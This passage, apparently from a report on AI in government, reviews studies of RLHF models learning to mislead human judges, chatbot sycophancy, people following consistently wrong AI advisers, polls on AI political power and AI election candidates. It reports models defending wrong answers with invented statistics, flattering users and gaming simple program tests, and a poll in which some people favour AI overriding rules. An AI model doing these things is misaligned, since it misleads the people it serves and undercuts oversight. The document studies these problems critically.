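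The judges assessed answers the model gave before and after training to 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of that task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

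| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics or consistent arguments, whereas the untrained ones had sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The judges took at least as much time as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and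 the models misled people far less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found problems that weaken this evidence. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The language model saw only its opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore could not teach the model to answer correctly and could only improve its arguments. When the researchers supplied the whole passage, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training on the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

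They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They don't dispute that training on approval creates a reason to mislead, and they accept that it has done so in commercial products. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens under normal conditions.

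Together, the two studies make it fairly clear that approval tracks quality when the judge has the evidence and enough time to use it, and the model can find the right answer. Many questions in government meet these conditions. For example, an official can check a summary of a law against the law itself. But someone asked to rate advice on a pension reform is like the judge without the passage, because most of the evidence about the reform's effects does not exist yet.

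A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured how training for approval affects a model's style by counting empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) in its answers. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a rise of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent in a test that used a marketplace scenario. Such language is harder for readers to catch than a false date or sum because it contains no definite error.

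### Whether people prefer to be flattered

If users disliked sycophancy, competition between developers would remove it. The best-known evidence that users like it is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

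In one experiment from their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot flattered people about as much as commercial models did, while the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

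Those participants each saw only one version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Most of the people who chose it said that it had understood them best. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that its advice was the most useful, so many of them were probably looking for company rather than advice.

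The evidence on the other side is just as substantial. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made decisions slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

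Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic version. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one and were, if anything, less keen to use it again. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot that behaved like an ordinary commercial model with one that flattered less. People seem to prefer about as much agreement as current products give them to either more or less.

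*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) supports this reading. Naveed and Fain gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and tested whether it kept its answers when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong one. When told to put accuracy first, the model ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with strongly sycophantic ones. On neutral questions, with no user pushing back, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so their knowledge was about equal.

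Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. The accurate version also scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model. In terms of the earlier model of trust, the version that gave better results made a worse impression. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, and they could not tell whether the low ratings came from the accurate version's disagreement or its tone. People may have disliked its tone, which a developer could change without making it less honest.

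### What developers have fixed

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. No model in these later studies has been as sycophantic by default as ChatGPT was that week. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. The heavily flattering version they had made for the experiment was much more sycophantic than any model on the market.

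Sycophancy has persisted at its ordinary level, though. On three sets of questions where an answer could match the user's stated view, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini did so 72–80% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. It is a small model, and larger ones may do better. But a paragraph of instructions made it much firmer, so the developer could have made it firmer by default. The firmer version received lower ratings, which suggests one commercial reason for not doing so.

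### A government that trains on satisfaction

A public agency could easily create the same incentive. Suppose a benefits office deploys a chatbot and adjusts it to earn better ratings at the end of each conversation. A claimant who is told she qualifies will probably give a good rating, and she may not learn that the answer was wrong until the office rejects her claim weeks later. The chatbot could therefore learn to mislead claimants without anyone instructing it to. Collecting the ratings after the office decides the claims would remove most of the problem, because claimants would then know whether the advice had been right.

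Elected governments already face a version of this incentive. In the US, for example, the president's party gains votes from disaster relief. But politicians make most of their promises in public, where opponents and journalists can compare them, while a chatbot talks to each citizen privately and can adjust its answers to suit them.

Naveed and Fain gave models 1,591 personal conflicts, describing each one twice, once from each side. The ordinary model told both people that they were not in the wrong in 25% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. That answer would have satisfied both people, but a government cannot give it to both sides when it settles a dispute between a landlord and a tenant or decides which of two towns gets the hospital. A system trained on people's satisfaction would have had little practice in giving any other answer.

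## Do people notice when an AI adviser is wrong?

A flattering adviser does little lasting harm if people stop following it once its advice turns out to be bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people do stop by giving them an adviser that had been right every time, half the time or never, and measuring how much this record affected whether they took its advice. The persuasion experiments described earlier mostly measured the effect of a single conversation, so they could not show how trust changes with experience.

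### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the correct answers were counterintuitive. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It goes down, but only 19% of students in a preliminary test got this right.

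Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers noted whether the participant switched answers. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others received no feedback.

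In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. The table shows how many of them switched to its answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | People advised | Correct answers shown | Switched if adviser had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
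|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: AI, bare hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: AI, bare hint | 114 | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

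In Experiments 1 and 2, participants had felt unsure about the fifth question, so changing their minds was easy. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in Experiment 1. People who saw the correct answers followed the reliable adviser much more than the unreliable one, but 61% still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row. For people who didn't see the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference.

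Experiment 3 was a harder test for the AI, because participants had already answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which they had not done before. Both advisers argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question. With feedback, 67% of people followed the adviser that had always been right until then, and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. The 67% gave up a correct belief they had been almost sure of, because they had good reason to trust the adviser.

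Without feedback, people seem to have been unable to tell a consistently wrong adviser from a consistently right one. The wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the right one 38%, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people preferred the wrong adviser.

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall and hints persuaded 17%, so the AI's arguments added a great deal to the effect of its recommendation alone. However, a good record also raised people's trust in hints, so they may have learned how often the adviser's answer was right without forming a bond with a chatbot.

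### Catching an error and still trusting the adviser

People without feedback noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But in the fifth conversation, people who had heard four false answers were as ready to follow the adviser as people who had heard four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An official might similarly correct a mistake in a chatbot's briefing and still trust the rest.

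People's opinion of the adviser also didn't reliably predict whether they followed it. In Experiment 1, they rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed it. A survey that finds little trust in government AI would therefore not prove that officials ignore the AI's advice.

Participants resisted false answers better when they were sure of the answer themselves. Across the four experiments, participants who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was true than when it was false, compared with about one point for those who were 50% confident. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask for advice about things they are unsure of.

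People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted bad advice best. The effect was small, at about four percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. Participants who said they knew more about a subject did no better than others. But only 3% of self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence of how a treasury economist would respond to bad advice on tax.

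Flattery was the tactic most closely linked with success. When the AI disagreed with the participant, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high if its first message included flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, the sycophancy that training on approval encourages would also make an adviser's mistakes harder to resist.

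### Distrust of algorithms and too much trust in them

Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online, of whom 263 received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, participants finally chose the answer their adviser had been assigned 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. The comparison favours the AI, because the human advisers were ordinary people who had to defend an assigned answer to a puzzle they might not understand.

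In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the AI won 83% of its disagreements with participants and the human advisers won 50%. Nobody had told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of failure.

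This helps explain two older findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the idea of algorithm aversion. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), they showed that people punish algorithms for errors but forgive identical errors in humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described the opposite, algorithm appreciation. As *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises it, people are more likely to follow the same advice if it comes from an algorithm.

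In Experiment 4, people began by trusting the AI more than the human advisers. But an AI that had been wrong in two of four conversations persuaded only 55% of people in the fifth, compared with 90% for one that had made no mistakes. The human advisers' records made no significant difference. The AI lost more from its errors than the humans did, but it was still at least as persuasive. This may not mean that people forgave the AI's errors, though, because the human advisers often explained even correct answers badly and so gained little credit for being right.

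*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, reconciles the findings in another way. People prefer AI to humans, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they think it is more capable and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they prefer humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan, a business school, gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task people would rather leave to AI. On this account, citizens might accept an AI that forecasts tax revenue but object to one that decides who loses a disability benefit.

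*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. It found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, and the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

People who dislike AI decisions are unlikely to hand power to an AI, which makes a persuasive but incompetent AI ruler less likely. But this aversion depends on how capable people think the system is, and a persuasive system may convince them that it is more capable without improving. If the trend in Zehnle and colleagues' data continues, a general dislike of AI will also offer less protection in future.

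### Whether people are more careful when mistakes cost them

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so some may have followed advice they would have checked if more had been at stake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested this with reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that people could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly.

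In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, those who consulted the chatbot about a puzzle it got wrong rejected its answer 20% of the time. Another group, who were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right, rejected wrong advice 42% of the time. The researchers introduced the pay and the feedback together, so the result cannot show how much each contributed.

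Even in the paid group, people accepted most of the wrong advice. Regular users of the chatbot solved 41% of the puzzles it got wrong, while the whole group solved 64% of the puzzles they had to do without it. But regular users solved 85% of the puzzles it got right, so relying on it helped when it was accurate. Feedback could show them that the chatbot sometimes made mistakes, but not whether its next answer would be wrong.

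Relying on an AI also makes people less willing to admit that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, and the AI model nearly always answered them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

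In a later experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The researchers then offered 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. People with AI answered 17% correctly, compared with 33% for people who had the same incentive but no AI. The stakes were far smaller than a minister's, but "I don't know" is often the right answer in government because it gives officials a reason to gather evidence before they act.

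These two studies also weaken another objection to the work of Jones and colleagues, which is that they told their AI to argue for an assigned answer, while most real advisers have no such instruction. Shaw and Nave's chatbot misled people who had chosen to ask it for help, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their model got wrong without being told to.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues have other limits. All the participants in the first three were psychology students at one American university, and no one else was tested without feedback. The researchers measured beliefs straight after five short conversations, whereas an official might use the same system for years and gradually learn its weaknesses. They also used puzzles with agreed answers, and caution that the results may not carry over to politics, where people have strong views tied to their identity. Committed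 partisans would probably be harder to persuade, but a civil servant with no fixed opinion on water pricing is more like the students.

### Why government resembles the condition without feedback

The participants who learned to distrust a bad adviser got feedback that was immediate, always correct and tied to a single piece of advice. Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get this outside a laboratory. Feedback can come late or, for some political questions, never. An outcome can also have so many causes that nobody can blame the adviser for a failure.

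Suppose an AI recommends a new way of teaching children to read. The first pupils to learn this way may not sit their final exams for ten years, and by then the government will probably have changed the exams, the funding and the minister. Any of these changes could explain a fall in results.

The minister also cannot see what would have happened without the advice, whereas participants in the experiments could compare the adviser's answer with the correct one. A randomised trial can show what happens without a policy in some cases, but not for a whole budget or a foreign policy. Voters also lack this comparison when they judge a government by its past results.

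### How long a bad policy can stay hidden

This example uses invented numbers to show how slowly evidence can build up. Suppose a country's economy normally grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On an AI's advice, the government adopts a policy that lowers average growth by 0.5 percentage points. To make the problem easier, suppose also that everyone knows the normal average exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the last.

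The standard error measures how far average growth over a period is likely to stray from its true value by luck. Over n years, it equals 2 / √n. By a common rule of thumb, an effect stands out from chance once it is at least two standard errors:

0.5 = 2 × (2 / √n), so √n = 8 and n = 64

The loss would therefore take 64 years to equal two standard errors. The last column of the table assumes that growth follows a normal distribution.

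| Years under the policy | Standard error of average growth (points) | Size of the loss in standard errors | Chance that growth averages 2% or more anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2% |

After a four-year term, there is almost a one-in-three chance that growth will have been normal or better, so the AI will seem to have given good advice. After 64 years, the economy will be about 27% smaller than it would have been. Even then, the measured loss will, by chance, be less than two standard errors about half the time.

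Judging a policy is usually harder in practice. Nobody knows exactly how fast the economy would have grown without it, and estimating this from an equally long period before the policy would require 128 years of data on each side. Recessions also often depress growth for several years in a row, so each year provides less information than it would if the years were independent.

However, larger mistakes show up much sooner. If a policy lowered annual growth by 2 percentage points, the effect would reach two standard errors in four years, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Economists can also detect smaller losses by averaging over many countries, as the study of populist leaders did, and a finance ministry can look for effects on investment or prices before they appear in total growth. Bad economic advice can therefore be detected, but a minister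 or voter who watches only the growth figures could follow a moderately bad adviser for a whole career without learning that it was bad.

Much government work does provide quick feedback. A hospital authority that uses an AI to forecast next week's admissions will soon know how accurate the forecasts are, and may rightly rely on the system for that task. Officials might then trust the same system on pensions, where they cannot check it. Beth Barnes described this danger.

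In Experiment 3, the AI gave people four pieces of good advice before trying to talk them out of a correct answer. It succeeded with 67% of those who had seen that the earlier advice was good, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. An official who had seen a year of accurate admissions forecasts would have a stronger reason to trust the system than these participants had, but no better way to check its advice on pensions.

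## AI candidates, and leaders who ask chatbots for advice

People who take a chatbot's advice on a puzzle might still refuse to let it govern their country. Pollsters have asked about this directly since at least 2019, and support for giving AI political power has reached 51% in one poll. A few candidates have promised voters that they would follow an AI, but most of them won 3% of the vote or less. Some politicians have also said that they consult chatbots, which they can do without anyone's permission.

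### A quarter of Europeans, or half

In January 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about letting an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2019* reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. *European Tech Insights 2021* put support at 51%. The university announced in a press release that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots.

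Support had not necessarily doubled, because the question was different. The 2021 survey asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". That proposal would leave some human MPs in place. The question also assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent well, which a voter would need to find out.

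The 2021 question about the algorithm offered only four answers, two in favour and two against, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. Many other questions in the survey let people say they didn't know, and between 11% and 41% of Europeans did so.

The 2019 average of 25% may also be too low for a fair comparison. The figures for the eight countries average 29%, and only Portugal's is below 25%. This may be because the researchers counted people who gave no answer in the overall figure but not in the national ones. On another question in that survey, 14% gave no answer, and leaving out that many people would raise 25% to 29%.

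The European average also covered different countries, with Estonia, Poland and Sweden replacing Ireland and Portugal. Among countries in both surveys, the change in support varied widely. Support stayed at 31% in the UK, but rose from 43% to 44% in the Netherlands and from 26% to 66% in Spain. Opinion in Spain could have changed that much during the pandemic, but a new question may have appealed more to Spaniards than to the British. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) did mention the opposition in its opening lines, including that of 69% of people in the UK.

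The 2021 respondents were more cautious about decisions that would affect them personally. After being told that AI is often more accurate than humans, only about 30% of Europeans said they would rather have an AI than a human decide on their welfare payments. So some people who would give an algorithm a seat in parliament would not let one decide on their benefits. Perhaps they were comparing the algorithm with politicians in the first case and with civil servants in the second. Europeans also said that ending corruption would do the most to improve their belief in democracy, so support for the algorithm may have mainly reflected opposition to MPs.

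### How later polls put the question

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored it. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pollsters asked whether people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy, "if AI continues to improve". Of the respondents, 41% were in favour, 49% were against and 10% were unsure.

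The same voters were almost as willing to let an AI determine people's rights (36%) or control all of the world's largest militaries (35%). It is hard to believe that a third of young Americans thought carefully about giving an AI that much military power and decided they favored it. Some may have been expressing disgust with existing institutions, which is how Heartland's Donald Kendal explains the results, and others may tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Support of 41% is still too high to dismiss, but it is a better indication of these voters' mood than of how they would vote.

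In June 2024, YouGov (2024) told 4,177 British adults about a candidate for mayor in Wyoming who would defer all his decisions to an AI bot. It then asked whether it was a good or bad idea for elected leaders to use AI "to help with" their decisions. Only about one in ten said it was a good idea. Because the question followed a description of complete deference to AI, a respondent who disliked the candidate's plan might have answered "bad idea" without objecting to a minister who uses a chatbot.

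Two American polls from around the 2026 midterm elections show a similar sensitivity to wording. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 8% thought AI should recommend how people should vote, and 73% thought it should not. But in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 36% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. People may object to an AI that tells the public how to vote but see no harm in consulting one privately. In Europe, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) found that 34% of young people would trust an AI app to vote for them.

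General attitudes to AI do not predict its use very well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it worsened. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 36% of voters rated information from the candidates themselves as more accurate than answers from AI, while 14% preferred the AI answers.

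### Thinking that AI would decide better, and still not wanting it to

The most useful surveys for this question come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI. For each round of its Global Dialogues, it recruits about 1,000 people online from dozens of countries. Participants are mostly young and urban, and the organisation warns that the results are not a representative poll.

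In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who does. Nearly half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

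So for every ten people who thought that AI could do better than their representatives, about one wanted it to take over. Many participants apparently care about who decides as well as how good the decisions are. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% that it should never set a criminal sentence. A widely endorsed reason was that humans, unlike AI, have to live with the consequences. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) likewise reports that 90% of people preferred a human boss to a "flawless AI".

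An AI system that persuades people it is competent removes only one of their reasons for refusing it power. If most of them want humans to decide however competent the AI is, that persuasion will not be enough to win it power. Such a preference counts against the scenario of a persuasive but incompetent AI ruler more than a simple lack of trust would.

The Collective Intelligence Project's figures on competence vary. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, gives 37% for the share who think AI could decide better, and *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38%. *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58%, but it compares AI with "local" elected representatives. People may think less of their councillors than of their members of parliament, but a gap of 20 points is a reason to treat all of these numbers as rough. In *Democracy and AI*, 28% of participants also agreed that an AI should override established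 rules or authorities if it calculated that the outcome would be better.

Trust in chatbots seems high compared with the alternatives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots. Agnew reports that 36.9% of participants distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted the companies' chatbots. This is odd, because a company decides how its chatbot behaves and can change that behavior overnight.

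The arrangement people liked best, in which an AI explains the issues and they decide, still lets the AI influence the result. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a housing plan makes the final choice, but the chatbot selects which facts to give them. Whether this amounts to deference depends on whether the person also consults other sources.

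The table compares some of these questions. The groups polled differ in age and country as well as in the questions they answered, so wording explains only part of the variation in results.

| Survey | What people were asked to support or agree with | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, Europe, 2021 | Giving some MPs' seats to an algorithm that maximises your interests | 51% |
| Rasmussen Reports, US voters under 40, 2025 | Giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy | 41% |
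| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | The view that AI could decide better than elected representatives | 37% |
| IE University, Europe, 2019 | Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2024 | Leaders using AI to help them decide, after hearing about one who would defer to it completely | 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries | An AI making community decisions on your behalf, as your first choice | 4% |

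### More trust and less control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how descriptions of AI in government change people's opinions of it. In the study, 1,198 people in the UK read short accounts of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and risk assessments for bail. Some accounts described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing the routine parts and stressed the benefits. The rest added to this description of AI a paragraph about one danger: that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

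After each account, participants rated their agreement with statements about the government on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials (3.71 versus 3.21). But they also felt more strongly that people were losing control over important decisions, by about 0.36 points above a baseline of 4.14. Both effects appeared in all three areas of government.

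Adding a paragraph about a danger had a much larger effect. Whichever danger people read about, their feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4, and their trust in the government fell below its level under human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI, although they had read about the same benefits as the other participants.

Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for AI, but that support collapses as AI use spreads and people learn about the drawbacks. A government could gain trust in its AI by describing the benefits before there are any results to judge, but a critic could reverse that trust with one good paragraph. Dependence on AI is the danger that would matter most if the AI governed badly, and people disliked it as soon as someone pointed it out.

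The experiment has three limitations. One of the two statements that measured trust was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so an account that praised AI's efficiency was bound to raise trust somewhat. The AI might also have compared better if the researchers had added a paragraph about the failings of human officials, who can be slow, opaque and hard to challenge too. Finally, the experiment dealt with taxes, welfare and bail, which are administrative work and very different from choosing a country's priorities.

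People in other studies draw a similar line between routine work and judgement. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found that citizens in the UK and Japan were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. People in both countries also prefer AI that assists members of parliament to AI that decides in their place, and resistance to AI making the decisions is especially strong in the UK.

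### VIC runs for mayor of Cheyenne

The candidate in YouGov's question was Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. He promised to let VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, make the decisions, which he would carry out as mayor. He argued that VIC had better ideas and understood government better than many people in office.

At first, Miller wanted VIC's name on the ballot. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected, calling the chatbot's candidacy "unprecedented and very disturbing". State law requires candidates to be qualified electors, which only humans can be. In the end, the ballot carried Miller's own name.

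OpenAI then cut off Miller's access to ChatGPT, saying he had broken its rules against using its products for political campaigning. A private company in another state could therefore switch off a mayoral candidate's adviser, and presumably a mayor's. This makes a bad AI ruler easier to remove than the scenario assumes, though the supplier would hold that power rather than the voters.

In the August primary, Miller received 327 of 11,041 valid votes, or 3.0%. He came fourth of the six candidates on the ballot, and only the top two went on to the general election. The sitting mayor, Patrick Collins, won 57% in the primary and kept his job in November.

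### Brighton, Tama and the Path to Rebirth

In the UK general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in Brighton Pavilion with a chatbot called AI Steve. The chatbot was meant to talk to residents at any hour and collect their policy ideas. Local volunteers would then score the ideas, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament as they directed. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

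Miller offered to obey the judgement of a chatbot, VIC, while Endacott offered to obey his constituents and use AI Steve to find out what they wanted. If AI Steve had misreported constituents' views, they could have noticed and corrected it, whereas bad decisions by VIC about Cheyenne could have gone unnoticed for years.

Most AI candidates have been promoted as good listeners. The developers of SAM, a "virtual politician" launched in New Zealand in 2017, designed it to represent voters' views. Michihito Matsuda, who campaigned for mayor of the Japanese city of Tama in 2018 with the image of a humanoid robot, said that AI would listen to residents' requests and evaluate them. He lost clearly, winning roughly 4,000 votes, or about 9%, in a field of three.

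Japan also has a party that named an AI as its leader. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded Path to Rebirth in January 2025. The party ran dozens of candidates for Tokyo's assembly that June and ten for the upper house of the national parliament in July. None of them won, and Ishimaru stepped down. His successor, Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI, announced in September that an AI would lead the party and that he would be its assistant.

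The AI's authority was narrow. Okumura said that it would not dictate members' political activities and would focus on matters such as how to distribute the party's resources. He had not yet decided when or how it would begin. The party had no seats in either chamber and therefore no public power to hand over, so the experiment could reveal little about how an AI governs. The party's defeats came before the AI was appointed, so they can't be counted as votes against AI.

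### Whether voters rejected AI or just weak candidates

Miller's promise to obey the chatbot VIC probably made little difference to most Cheyenne voters, who were never going to vote for an unknown candidate. He received 327 votes, slightly more than Buddy Tennant (292) and Justin Nadeau (288), two other minor candidates who made no such promise. If voters had felt a strong aversion to an AI mayor, he might have done noticeably worse than the other two, and if many had liked the idea, the worldwide press attention he received should have lifted him well above them.

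Candidates like these would have lost anyway. None had a large party or a record in high office, and Britain's electoral system puts small parties at a heavy disadvantage. The technology was also weak by later standards, and voters had no example of a town that VIC had run well. Even a voter open to an AI mayor in principle had good reasons to choose someone else.

Outsiders also had more reason to try this first, since a candidate with no chance of winning gives up nothing by promising to obey a chatbot and gains publicity. An established politician would be giving up power he expects to win. These elections therefore tested AI only with candidates who were unlikely to win anyway. They provide some evidence that the promise alone doesn't win votes, but almost none about what would happen if a popular politician made it.

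The gap between polls and votes would be expected if most support for AI rule is shallow. Poll respondents give up nothing by expressing support, and they can imagine an AI as good as they like. Voters have to choose a particular chatbot, and the particular human who will hold the office, over rivals they may find acceptable.

Eligibility rules did not stop a person from running on behalf of an AI in any of these cases. Wyoming law kept VIC's name off the ballot but let Miller run on the same promise. British law also requires a human candidate aged at least 18, and Endacott met that requirement. Such rules keep a person responsible for the decisions, but that person can change his mind about following the AI. Miller could have ignored VIC on his first day as mayor, and voters who had wanted an AI would have had to wait for the next election.

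Some politicians instead let AI do part of their talking but give it no authority to make decisions. Malaysia's prime minister has an avatar called PMX.AI, and the jailed mayor of Tirana also has one. The British MP Mark Sewards has a chatbot copy of himself that answers constituents' questions.

### A prime minister's second opinion

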